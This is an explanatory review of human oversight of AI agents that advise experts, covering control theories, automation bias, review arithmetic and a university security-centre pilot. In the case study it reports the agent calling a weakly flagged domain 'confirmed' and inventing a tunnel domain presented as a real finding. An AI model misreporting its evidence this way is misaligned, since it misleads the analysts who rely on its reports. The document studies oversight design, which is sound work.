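# Human oversight of AI agents that advise experts

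## What agentic decision support is and what control by an expert requires

An agentic decision-support system is a language model that chooses and carries out several steps, such as searches and calls to other software, to produce a recommendation for an expert. The expert is the trained person responsible for the decision, such as a security analyst, clinician or manager, and may accept, change or reject the recommendation. Human oversight here means that the expert supervises the system and has the authority to alter what it does or what follows from its output.

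Software has advised decision-makers since the 1960s. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) lists current examples, including COMPAS, which US courts use to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and Viogen, which Spanish police use to estimate the risk of repeated gender-based violence. These tools typically compute a score from a fixed set of inputs. An agent built on a language model also finds the inputs, so the expert receives a recommendation along with evidence that the same system selected.

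The strength of the evidence about experts working with such agents depends on the setting it comes from. A system in production does real work for its regular users, and a pilot does so for a limited group. A simulation uses invented cases or actors, while an experiment compares conditions set up by researchers. A good result in a simulated clinic is some reason, though not a very strong one, to expect a good result in a real clinic.

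### One insurance claim and three kinds of system

Suppose a household claims €4,100 from its insurer after a pipe burst, and a claims handler must decide how much to pay. The agent opens the policy and finds that it excludes slow leaks. It retrieves earlier claims from the same address, checks the weather record for frost that night and compares the plumber's invoice with a price list. The invoice mentions corrosion, which would point to a slow leak, so the agent also searches for an inspection report, which nobody told it to do. It then recommends a payment of €3,200 and attaches its reasons and the supporting documents, which the handler reads before deciding.

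The detour to the inspection report shows that the system is an agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, defines an agent by a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome and starts again. A chatbot that gives a single answer has no such loop. The handler would paste in the invoice and the policy and ask whether the policy covers the damage. Because she chose the documents, she would know roughly what the reply was based on. With the agent, she can find out what the reply is based on only from the trace, the record of the agent's steps, tool calls and intermediate results. An agent that acts alone would run the same loop and then send the €3,200 to the household before anyone had looked at the case.

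The distinction between an agent and a fixed program is less clear in practice. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, describes 20 systems that serve real users, 16 of which follow a sequence of tasks that engineers set in advance. One automates insurance approvals and always looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks. The model is free only within each of those stages. This report still counts such a system as agentic because the model chooses what to retrieve, but it has much less freedom than the word "agent" suggests.

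### Four functions and the limits on each

In 2000 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed that designers divide automation into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each to a different degree. In the burst pipe example, the three kinds of system differ in which of these functions they automate and how far.

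| Function | Chatbot with a single answer | Agentic decision support | Agent acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Handler | Agent | Agent |
| Analysing it | Chatbot | Agent | Agent |
| Choosing | Handler, perhaps after a suggestion | Agent proposes, handler decides | Agent |
| Acting | Handler | Handler, or software after her sign-off | Agent |

Organisations that promise to keep a person in charge usually mean the lower two rows, where a person makes the choice or gives sign-off, an explicit approval without which the recommendation has no effect. The upper two rows are what researchers call evidence synthesis, which is finding, selecting and condensing the information on which a decision rests. A handler who makes the final decision but has read only the agent's file relies on the agent to have included everything relevant. She can catch a misquoted policy by opening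 the policy, but to notice that the agent never found last year's claim for the same pipe, she would have to repeat the search. The verification cost, meaning the time and effort needed to check a claim without redoing the work, is therefore small for the first kind of mistake and close to that of the whole job for the second. Early mistakes also appear to be common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed agent runs and estimates that the error typically entered about a fifth of the way through, although a language model did the annotation.

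Under bounded autonomy, an agent acts alone only within limits set beforehand and must hand over to a person outside them. The same four functions help to define these limits. For each function, the organisation states what the agent may do alone and what the expert does, and this is the division of labour between them. The insurer might let the agent read claims files but not medical records, run any calculation, settle claims below €500 by itself, and prepare larger ones for a handler.

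*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) uses separate scales for an AI system's independence and its access. Autonomy is how far the system operates without a person, and its five levels run from a user who commands every step to one who only watches. Agency is what the system can perceive and affect. At the lowest level, a model reasons over text someone has supplied. Higher levels add read-only access to outside sources, then changes that are easy to undo, then final submissions and payments. Safin and Balta argue that the two scales constrain each other, so the less chance a person has to correct errors, the less the system should be able to do. For example, an agent that reads new legislation all day and posts briefings can run unattended because it cannot alter any record. They support their argument with worked examples from public administration and a sketched diagram,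 but no measurements, so it is best read as design reasoning.

They also distinguish two ways of stopping an agent. A checkpoint, such as sign-off before payment, interrupts the work at a fixed step whatever the agent has produced. In escalation, the agent itself hands over a case, for instance because the documents conflict or the agent's confidence is low. The insurer's €500 threshold needs no judgement from the model, but escalation on low confidence needs a lot, and Reid and colleagues note that language models frequently misstate their confidence. An agent that assigns high confidence to a wrong answer will not escalate the case on that basis. Escalation is still attractive because a checkpoint on every case takes up the expert's time on cases that did not need her.

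### Two accounts of control

An expert has meaningful control when she can understand the recommendation, has time and reason to judge it, and can change what happens. This definition condenses a longer debate. The two especially influential accounts in that debate agree that putting a person somewhere in the process is not enough, but differ on what else is required.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be mitigating risk. On their account, someone who oversees a system is effective if and only if she meets four conditions, which together let her reliably avert a risk. She needs causal power (some action would avert the risk), epistemic access (she knows of the risk and the action), self-control (she is able to carry the action out) and fitting intentions (she wants to carry it out).

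Causal power is the power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. When a system only gives advice, it may be enough that the user can disregard it, as when an admissions committee sets aside a ranking. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. If the insurer's payment software releases the agent's figure at midnight whether or not the handler has opened the file, her reject button is a pseudo-option for every file she has not opened by then.

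Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what they would lead to. The handler does not have to know how a language model works, but if this agent cannot access claims from before the insurer changed its database, she does have to know that.

Self-control is the overseer's ability to decide on a course of action and follow through with it, which also requires sustained attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's attention wanders. A handler reviewing her two-hundredth correct recommendation of the week is in a similar position.

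The last condition, fitting intentions, rules out an overseer who could prevent harm but does not care to. Malice is the extreme case, but a conflict of roles seems more likely in offices. Sterz and colleagues point out that such a conflict can arise when the same person oversees the system and uses it for her own decisions. This is the normal arrangement in agentic decision support. A handler has a reason to accept the agent's advice if her bonus depends on closed files or if she must write a report after every override. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops, adds that interface designers cannot stop people with bad intentions but can make good intentions more likely by making the work satisfying.

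Sterz and colleagues treat all this as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given job. In their view, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also means well. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) fits this view. Participants oversaw a drone that crashed, and those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. This is evidence about how people perceive their responsibility, and it doesn't show whether they are responsible.

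The other account, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), started with what it would mean for people to stay in control of weapons that select their own targets. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light goes on is in the loop but controls very little. The paper draws on the philosophy of free will to propose two necessary conditions for control. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, it must be possible to trace the outcome back to at least one human along the chain of design and operation. According to Kozlovski, later work requires that this person understand what the system can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. The person also needs suitable training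 and technology that allows them to act on that responsibility, so appointing someone to take the blame does not meet the condition.

The accounts differ most clearly in what they assess. The four conditions describe a person, so one can check them for a particular handler, while tracking describes a system, which Kozlovski stresses includes the people, rules and institutions around the software. The accounts also differ on intervention. Sterz and colleagues put the power to intervene first. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that, for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, control rests mainly on whether the system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons, and less on a causal link between them.

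Two versions of the insurance case show how the accounts differ. In the first, the claims department has built an agent that follows its policies faithfully, and a manager there understands the agent's weaknesses and accepts responsibility for them, but the handler has eight seconds per file and clicks "accept". The tracking and tracing conditions may well be met, but the handler fails the test of epistemic access, and her sign-off adds nothing. In the second, a well-informed handler with plenty of time works with an agent that ranks claims only by expected cost and ignores hardship, which the insurer's own rules require staff to consider. She meets all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions. The agent alone does not track the relevant reasons, and the arrangement as a whole tracks them only as long as she corrects for hardship herself. Sterz and colleagues' test is more usable for judging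 an individual expert's position. The tracking condition is better at exposing an agent built around the wrong considerations, a flaw that a diligent expert can hide for years by compensating for it.

Kozlovski objects that reasons do not always single out a best choice, which matters for any system that recommends one option. Two settlements of a claim may be equally defensible, one because it is quick and generous, the other because it treats like cases alike. Tracking requires the system to respond to the balance of reasons, but here that balance does not settle the matter. If the agent returns a single figure, the handler may never learn that she had a choice to make. The full title of *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians' attitudes to clinical decision support, includes the same complaint, that the AI "only shows me one road".

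### Too much reliance and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice, or to miss what it failed to flag, because one relies on it. Human-factors researchers call accepting wrong advice an error of commission and missing something an error of omission. The handler makes an error of commission if she approves €3,200 although the agent has misread the exclusion for slow leaks. She makes an error of omission if the agent does not mention last year's claim and she does not look for it. Errors of omission are harder to guard against when the agent gathers the evidence, because the page contains no wrong statement for her to disagree with.

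Sterz and colleagues note that the bias becomes more likely when a system works well, because attending to something else is then a rational use of time, so laziness is a poor explanation for it. If nothing bad happens for a while, carelessness becomes a habit. One countermeasure they discuss is to let the expert form her own view before she sees the output, since a figure she has already seen pulls her judgement towards it. This is awkward with an agent, because the handler would first have to do the reading that the insurer bought the agent to do. She may also lose the skill if she stops doing that reading altogether.

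Under-reliance is the opposite failure, in which the expert rejects or ignores correct advice. Sterz and colleagues attribute it to too little trust in the system or too much confidence in oneself. It appears as an override, the expert's decision to depart from the recommendation, but a good override looks the same at the time. Advising experts to be more sceptical will probably increase both good and bad overrides.

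### When review makes things worse

Review improves the outcome only if the mistakes a reviewer corrects outweigh the ones she introduces. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. The reviewer corrects 40% of these, which removes 20 errors and leaves 30. She also wrongly changes 3% of the 950 correct ones, which adds 28.5 errors. Review therefore raises the number of errors from 50 to 58.5, or by 17%, even though she leaves 97% of the correct recommendations intact.

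Write *e* for the agent's error rate, *c* for the catch rate (the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer puts right) and *s* for the spoil rate (the share of right ones that she turns into wrong ones). The error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*.

Review breaks even when this equals *e*, which happens when

*e* × *c* = (1 − *e*) × *s*.

The reviewer breaks even when the error rate times the catch rate equals the share of correct recommendations times the spoil rate. Solving for the catch rate gives *c* = *s*(1 − *e*)/*e*. In the example that is 0.03 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 0.57, so she must catch more than 57% of the wrong recommendations to do more good than harm. This threshold depends heavily on the agent's error rate.

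| Agent's error rate | Catch rate needed at a 3% spoil rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12% |
| 10% | 27% |
| 5% | 57% |
| 3% | 97% |
| 2% | 147%, which is impossible |

If a reviewer spoils 3% of an agent's correct outputs, she adds more errors than she removes whenever the agent's error rate is below about 2.9%, even if she catches every mistake. She is also unlikely to keep catching the same share of mistakes as the agent improves. If reliable systems make reviewers less attentive, that share falls while the share she must catch for review to reduce errors overall rises.

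The calculation counts all errors equally, so it isn't a case against review. In the example, review does more good than harm if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than about 1.4 times as harmful as overriding a correct one. A hospital worried about missing sepsis might easily exceed that ratio, while an insurer might not. There may also be a reason to involve a responsible person even when this doesn't reduce the number of errors, though Sterz and colleagues report the criticism that such oversight can merely legitimise an imperfect system.

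Escalation could reduce the number of errors even if the reviewer gets no better. Suppose the agent hands over 200 of the 1,000 cases, including 35 of the 50 wrong ones. If the reviewer still corrects 40% of the wrong cases she sees and spoils 3% of the right ones, she corrects 14 and spoils about 5, so the total number of errors falls from 50 to about 41. If the 200 cases were chosen at random, they would include about 10 wrong ones, and the total would rise to nearly 52. The benefit therefore depends on whether the agent, or some other filter, can identify the cases that are more likely to be wrong.

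### How organisations supervise the agents they have deployed

The broadest evidence on actual practice comes from Pan and colleagues, who surveyed practitioners building agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Of 306 valid survey responses, they kept the 86 that concerned systems in production or in a pilot. Two of their results are often cited to show how closely people watch agents, though both are weaker evidence than they sound. They found that 68% of deployed agents run at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and that 74% depend primarily on human evaluation.

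The first rests on 60 answers to a question about how many steps or cycles a system can run autonomously "until user input is required". The lowest options were "four or fewer" and "ten or fewer", and 47% of the systems fell into the lowest band. (Pan and colleagues write "at most 10" in the abstract and "fewer than 10" in the body; the answer options match the abstract.) User input could mean an expert examining a recommendation or a customer typing the next request, and 40% of the surveyed systems mainly served external customers. A short run also doesn't always reflect concern about oversight. In the interviews, teams also explained their step limits by the difficulty of the problem, the unpredictability of the model's planning and the need for speed.

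The second figure rests on 31 answers to a question about which methods in a system gave its builders confidence in the quality of its output. Respondents could tick as many as applied. Seventy-four percent ticked some form of human checking, and 52% ticked a model that judges the output of another model. Nobody said which method mattered most, so "primarily" is Pan and colleagues' interpretation. The human methods listed also included crowdsourced ratings and deliberate attempts to break the system, neither of which involves an expert reviewing live cases.

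The interviews, with 14 teams in production and 6 in a pilot, give more detail on how agents and people divide the work. One agent proposes fixes for failures in live computer systems, and engineers carry them out. Six teams give their agents read-only access, so that nothing changes without a person. All the teams that use a model as judge combine it with human review. The judge scores each output, and experts review the low-scoring ones and, in some systems, a random sample of the high-scoring ones. This is the selective review from the arithmetic above, with the random sample added to catch cases where the judge is confident but wrong.

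The sample over-represents the researchers' own professional networks, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Pan and colleagues advise against reading the percentages as fixed estimates of prevalence. The fieldwork is also a year old, and models change within months. It seems safe to conclude that in 2025 many organisations kept deployed agents under tight control, largely because they could not get them to work reliably enough without it.

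Even the teams find it harder to establish how well the human checking works. Fifteen of the 20 had no set of test cases with known answers. The insurance team learned of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. A team in that position can count how often its experts override the agent, but it cannot tell which overrides corrected a mistake and which replaced a correct recommendation.

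## A university security centre: the agent gathers evidence and the analyst decides

An override count is more informative when someone can compare the agent's draft with the report the expert filed. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for 108 tickets at a large university's security operations centre, the office that monitors its networks and computers for signs of intrusion. During 14 months of fieldwork, two doctoral students worked regular shifts there as entry-level analysts. They built an agent for the work they were learning, used it themselves, and in the last four months ran a pilot in which a few other analysts used it on real tickets.

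The centre's analysts triage alerts. Detection software raises an alert whenever activity matches a rule, and an analyst decides whether the cause is an intrusion or a harmless event. Most alerts have harmless causes, but each one becomes a ticket. The analyst either closes the ticket with a report giving her verdict, the evidence and any action she recommends, or passes it to a more senior colleague.

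To reach a verdict, the analyst usually has to find out whether the outside address is known to be malicious, which machine inside the university contacted it, and who owns that machine. The answers are in separate systems, each with its own login and query language. Banstola and colleagues observed that analysts spent much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to the next, and only a small fraction of the time making the judgement. They therefore automated the collecting and drafting, and left the decision to the analyst.

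### One ticket from alert to report

*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, an earlier workshop paper by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou (February 2026), includes a trace of the model's work on a real ticket. The alert reported that a university machine had contacted an outside server and that the traffic matched the signature of a backdoor called SteamCleanup. The model received the ticket and a system prompt, standing instructions that describe the centre's procedure. It then alternated between reasoning about what information was still missing and calling a tool to get it.

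1. It searched the network logs for traffic between the two addresses.
2. It looked up the outside domain and address on VirusTotal, a service that collects the verdicts of many antivirus engines. Seventeen of 95 engines flagged the domain, and none flagged the address.
3. It searched a second log source for the internal address of the machine.
4. It looked up that address in the records of the system that assigns addresses to devices, which gave the machine's hardware address and name.
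5. It retrieved the owner's name from the university's directory.
6. It wrote a report concluding that the machine was probably compromised, and recommended isolating it and blocking the outside domain.

The first five steps are lookups, and an analyst can check any of them by repeating one query. The sixth is a judgement, worded more strongly than the lookups justify. The report calls the domain a "confirmed" control server for the backdoor, although fewer than a fifth of the engines had flagged it.

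The version that the analysts later used worked in the same way. It ran mostly on GLM-4.7-Flash, an openly available model small enough to run on a single machine inside the centre, so no sensitive data left the university. The leading commercial models are much larger, so some of the agent's errors may be specific to a small model. The agent could call only a fixed set of read-only functions, and software checked the form of every request. It could not close a ticket, disable an account or block an address. Banstola and colleagues conclude that a run that goes wrong wastes an investigation but leaves the centre's systems unchanged. That is true of the agent's own actions, but an analyst who accepts a draft that mistakenly says "benign" can leave an intruder on the network.

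The interface shows the analyst the full trace during the run. She can ask questions, add facts, request another search, or edit the system prompt and start again. In one ticket from the February paper, an alert warned of SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in a web request. The agent relied on the signature and on VirusTotal and drafted a verdict of "malicious". It had access to the traffic itself but didn't examine it until the researcher working the ticket, who was sceptical, told it to. The traffic was a request for an image with "Reverse(1)" in its file name, and the agent changed its verdict to a likely false alarm.

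### What the analysts kept and what they changed

The 108 tickets date from 29 April to 31 July 2026. Managers limited access to the agent to experienced analysts, who had all worked at the centre for at least six months, so that errors in the drafts were less likely to go unnoticed. Six analysts used the agent, and three of them handled 100 of the tickets. The analysts chose which tickets to give it.

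The analysts reused at least some of the draft text on 98 tickets (91%). They agreed with the agent's verdict on 72 (67%) and kept its recommended action on 74 (69%). The last figure is flattering. In 38 of those 74 cases the agent had found the alert benign and recommended doing nothing, so there was nothing to strike. Of the other 70 drafts, the analysts struck the recommendation on 34, or nearly half. (In two of these, somebody had already taken the recommended action.)

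When an analyst struck the recommendation, she rarely rejected the agent's investigation. Banstola and colleagues scored how similar each draft was to the closing report, and the median was 94% where the analyst had struck the recommendation and 97% where she had kept it. When she struck it, she typically cut the final sentences and filed the agent's evidence and analysis under her own name. A single "acceptance rate" would hide the fact that analysts decide separately whether to adopt the agent's evidence and whether to adopt its judgement.

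The counts that Banstola and colleagues report also show in which direction the verdicts moved.

| Agent's draft verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst left uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

The analysts changed 36 verdicts, making 34 of them less severe, and left every benign draft as it was. This pattern would arise if the agent warned too often but was right whenever its verdict was benign, or if analysts examined alarming drafts closely and accepted reassuring ones with little scrutiny. The second possibility matters more in security, because a wrong "benign" verdict means a missed attack.

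On 26 tickets the analyst also deleted the agent's statement that it was uncertain and filed a benign verdict. She may have been right every time, since her job is to resolve doubt. But a supervisor who reads only the closing report won't learn that the agent was uncertain.

The seven outright conflicts, in which the agent drafted "malicious" and the analyst filed "benign", were mostly matters of judgement. The researchers considered only one a clear error by the agent. In five, the agent and the analyst disagreed about how much weight to give the outside address's clean reputation against a malicious signature. In four of those five, the firewall had already dropped the traffic, so the analyst saw no reason to act, while the agent still classed the attempt as malicious. The agent was arguably judging what the sender intended, while the analyst was judging whether the university had a problem.

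Research on chatbots gives some reason to expect analysts to separate evidence from judgement. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts wanted help with computer commands in 31% of the queries, most often to understand what a command does, and help with wording in 22%. Only 4% of the queries were requests for a direct answer, according to Digitalisation World's *Enhancing cybersecurity with ChatGPT-4*. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts keep the decision for themselves, and advise designers to favour evidence over recommendations.

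Their data are weaker evidence for this than they appear. GPT-4 had no access to the company's systems, and company policy barred analysts from pasting in confidential data. Without the details of a case, GPT-4 was a poor source of verdicts, so analysts had little reason to ask it for one. The university's agent had access to the case and offered a verdict every time, so the analysts' selective use of it is better evidence of a real preference.

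Practitioners also state this preference in interviews. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study of 25 security centre workers, most participants valued language models for repetitive tasks such as reporting, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents.

### Screenshots and the cost of checking

At first the agent reported the results of its lookups as text, and the analysts used it on only three tickets in more than four weeks. They told the researchers that they always attached screenshots from VirusTotal and the log systems to their own reports. One insisted on repeating each query by hand, which defeated the purpose of having an agent.

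The researchers then changed the tools so that, at each lookup, an automated browser opened the source's web page and took a screenshot for the draft. The first ticket with these screenshots dates from 28 May, and analysts used the agent on 105 tickets over the next nine weeks. The agent's share of the centre's tickets rose from about 1% in the first four weeks of the deployment to 48% in the last four. The median similarity between the draft and the closing report rose from 50% to 97%.

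The rise in similarity is weak evidence, because the earlier median comes from only three tickets. The rise in use is more convincing, but other things also changed. Analysts wrote their own system prompts, the researchers added a new default prompt in July, and the agent's most enthusiastic users worked more shifts in some weeks than in others.

Banstola and colleagues attribute the change to verifiability, which amounts to claims being easy to check. The model writes the draft's text, and it can write that a service flagged an address when no lookup returned that result. With only the text, the analyst has to run the lookup to find out. The screenshot comes from the tool software, and a model that produces only text cannot forge it, so the analyst can now check that claim at a glance.

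A small calculation shows why the difference matters. Checking is worth the effort if

*p* × *L* > *V*,

where *p* is the probability that the claim is wrong, *L* is the loss if a wrong claim gets through, and *V* is the verification cost, assuming that the check always finds the error. Suppose that 2% of the agent's reputation claims are wrong and each wrong one costs an hour of later work. The expected loss per claim is 1.2 minutes. It isn't worth spending three minutes to repeat the query, but a ten-second look at an image is clearly worth it. An analyst who skips the three-minute check is making a reasonable choice with her own time, though she may be underestimating *L* if the hour of work falls on somebody else or the claim concerns a real intruder.

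In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested a cost-benefit account of this kind. Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations do not stop people from accepting wrong advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that checking the explanations in those experiments had been about as hard as doing the task. They asked online workers which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its proposed path highlighted on the maze.

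In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no notable difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. It reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, where finding the exit unaided is laborious but following a coloured line is easy. In further experiments in the series, the explanation reduced over-reliance more when it was easier to follow, and people over-relied less when correct answers paid more. On this account, an explanation helps when checking it takes much less effort than doing the task.

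Security triage resembles the large maze in that the full investigation is tedious and a screenshot is quick to read. But the comparison is seriously limited because an agent's errors may not be visible in its evidence. In the maze, whenever the simulated AI was wrong, its highlighted path ran through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could see the error. The participants also had no specialist knowledge and nothing at stake beyond a small payment.

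The one clear error among the seven conflicts illustrates this. A Windows machine had contacted a harmless website that reports a visitor's internet address. This triggered an alert because some malware uses such sites, and the alert's reference section linked to the VirusTotal page of one malware sample as background. The agent looked up the sample and wrote as though it had been found on the machine. A screenshot of that page would have been genuine but shown nothing about the machine. Screenshots show that a source contains a result, but the analyst still has to judge whether the agent looked up the right thing and what the result means for the case. They also don't reveal evidence that the agent never looked for, and Banstola and colleagues cite work in which fully automatic incident summaries often omitted critical details.

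Convenience could also explain the rise in use. The analysts already had to put screenshots in their reports, and the new version saved them from having to make their own. They kept at least some of the agent's images on 90% of the later tickets, which fits both explanations. A version that showed analysts the images but didn't let them copy them into the report would help to separate the two explanations, but nobody has tried that here.

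### Fifteen tunnel alerts and one invented domain

One detection rule produced 15 of the 26 tickets that the agent called uncertain and the analysts closed as benign. The internet company Cloudflare offers a free "tunnel" that makes a program on someone's computer reachable from outside. Each tunnel gets a web address made of four common words, and the rule fires when traffic matches that pattern. Attackers use these tunnels to control infected machines, but students also use them to show a friend the website they are building.

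The agent examined each alert separately, found an unusual connection that could have a malicious use, and left the verdict open. The analysts knew that students at this university run their own devices and that such tunnels are normal there, but none of the agent's tools provided this information. Banstola and colleagues describe the problem as a missing prior (an estimate, made before looking at the evidence, of how common attacks are among such cases), not a failure of reasoning.

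By Bayes' rule, the odds that a tunnel is malicious after an alert equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how much more often the detection rule fires for malicious tunnels than for harmless ones. The detection rule responds to a pattern that all default tunnels share, so it fires equally often for both kinds. The multiplier is therefore 1, and the alert doesn't help the analyst distinguish between them. If one campus tunnel in 200 were malicious (an invented figure), the probability for any given ticket would be 0.5%. At a bank where no employee has a reason to open a tunnel, the probability might be 20% with the same evidence.

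So the analysts were probably right to close these tickets, and the agent was right to say that its evidence didn't settle them. But relying on the base rate alone is risky. If one in 200 such tickets is an attack, someone who closes 15 of them without looking further has a 7% chance of missing at least one attack. An intruder who knows that the campus is full of student tunnels can also hide among them. No one tested the analysts' estimate, which came from experience in the same centre, where a missed attack would have looked like another harmless tunnel. At least one analyst was stricter about tunnels and told the agent to revise a report to recommend blocking Cloudflare's tunnel domain.

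The centre could add the local fact to the system prompt, which analysts can edit. The agent would then presumably draft "benign" for most tunnel alerts and save the analysts some work. But the analysts never overturned a benign draft in these 108 tickets, so the change might also remove the only point at which a person thinks about the tunnel.

Another ticket from the same kind of rule produced the most worrying error in the study. The agent reported a suspicious tunnel address that the model had made up. The address had the usual four words, but it appeared neither in the alert nor in any tool's output. Two other recorded mistakes, in which the agent called a tool wrongly, produced visible error messages, but the invented address looked exactly like a real finding. The analyst discovered the problem only because she asked the agent where the domain had come from.

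### How vigilant the analysts were

Security managers often worry that analysts will trust an agent too much. Banstola and colleagues write that their observations "seem to alleviate this concern", and cite the changed verdicts, the struck recommendations and the invented domain. Their data contain further support that they did not use. On 51 tickets, nearly half, the closing report included at least one image that the agent had not captured, which suggests that the analyst had looked something up herself. On 12 tickets she filled in details about a device, user or message that the agent's tools had failed to find.

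Other figures are less reassuring. Analysts tended to keep nearly all of a draft or discard it. The draft was at least 95% similar to the closing report on 59 tickets and less than 75% similar on 28. Even a report written from scratch scores about 50%, because it mentions the same addresses and machines. After starting the agent, analysts sent it a further message on only 17 tickets. An analyst who reads a draft carefully, finds it correct and files it unchanged leaves the same record as one who files it without reading much of it.

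Similarity is also a poor measure of trust. Median similarity was 70% on the 38 tickets that ran under the original system prompt and 94% on the 15 that ran under the researchers' revised prompt, although the revision changed only the report's layout, not the reasoning or the tools. It was 98% where analysts had written their own prompts. Banstola and colleagues argue that analysts became more comfortable trusting the agent as they shaped its behaviour. It seems at least as likely that people make fewer edits to a report that already has their preferred headings.

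The two coders compared the drafts with tool results and recorded only one case of invented evidence, which is some reassurance about fabrication. But no outside analyst investigated the tickets again, so nobody knows how many wrong verdicts both the agent and the analyst missed. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that their analysts were not independent judges of accuracy, and suggest hiring others to redo some of the tickets. That would settle little with so few tickets, because even if reviewers re-examined all 38 benign drafts and found no missed attack, the true miss rate could still be up to about 8% at the 95% confidence level.

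An offline test shows why the benign drafts deserve this attention. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports results on 1,247 alerts for which the right answer was known. Of five existing approaches to triage with a language model, the one with the best overall score missed 40.4% of the attacks. The researchers' own new system missed 3.1%. Neither rate can be applied to the university, which had different alerts, tools and models. But systems that do the same job can evidently differ more than tenfold in the share of attacks they miss, and the university could not tell from its records whether its own system misses many or few.

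The pilot's conditions also favoured careful use. The analysts were experienced, the tool was experimental, and they used it at their own risk. They may also have picked tickets they expected the agent to handle well. Banstola and colleagues wonder whether trust would change if management formally approved the agent. Towards the end of the pilot, one of the heaviest users remarked that they no longer worked tickets without it, which suggests some growing dependence. Novices with a compulsory tool and a long queue would be a harder test, and most security centres that buy such an agent will probably be closer to those conditions.

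### Time saved

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the agent saved its three main users 30 to 50% of their time per ticket. The system recorded the time from loading a ticket to closing it, but nobody had timed the same analysts working by hand, so the comparison relies on estimates the analysts gave in interviews before the deployment.

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the agent | Analyst's earlier estimate by hand |
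|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour if novel |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20 to 30 if complex |

The recorded times include interruptions, so they overstate the work involved. But the analysts chose the tickets, and easy ones would have been quick without an agent. A5's figures fit either a saving on complex tickets or a loss on routine ones. All three analysts said afterwards that the agent saved them time, and A2 said it left more time to investigate a ticket in depth. If that is typical, the agent might improve investigations more than it shortens them, but the study did not measure their quality.

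The February paper makes a proper comparison, but on only eight tickets. Its researchers processed each ticket twice, once by hand and once with the agent, and alternated which came first. They report a time saving of about 40%, though the total time in their table falls by 36%. The order made a large difference. The agent's run took 56% less time when it came second but only 4% less when it came first, because the researchers then already knew the case when they worked by hand.

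Comparing only first encounters avoids that problem. Four tickets took an average of 15.9 minutes by hand, and the four others took an average of 10.0 minutes with the agent, 37% less. But the tickets were different, and the people who timed the work had built the tool, as Banstola and colleagues point out. A time saving of around a third on routine tickets seems plausible on this evidence, but a firm estimate would need independent analysts and random assignment.

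### Microsoft's agent for missed attacks

*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes a security agent that runs at a much larger scale, in production at tens of thousands of organisations. It takes incidents that already have alerts, searches the surrounding records for malicious activity those alerts missed, and issues a new alert if it finds any. Other Microsoft products do the triage, so the agent's published figures are not a test of triage. The university's agent starts when an analyst gives it a ticket, whereas Microsoft's runs continuously in the background, and customers first see its work as a finished alert.

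Like the university's agent, this system alternates between planning questions and gathering evidence, but with tighter limits. It gets two rounds per incident and a maximum number of tasks, and software suppresses any alert that lacks supporting evidence. The system also leaves existing alerts out of the evidence it gathers, so that they don't bias the model towards finding an attack. Leaving them out might have prevented the university agent's mistake with the malware sample, which began with background material in the alert itself.

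Microsoft's security experts reviewed 1,764 of the new alerts for novelty, not correctness. They found that 84% added a missing stage of the attack and 89% identified a newly involved machine, account or other entity, while 1.5% were redundant or of little value. The evidence on correctness comes from customers, who graded 1,088 alerts over 120 days and confirmed 80.1% of them. Freitas and Gharib describe this feedback as sparse and unevenly distributed. The customers had also read the agent's own account of the attack, so their judgements were about as independent of the agent as those of the university's analysts.

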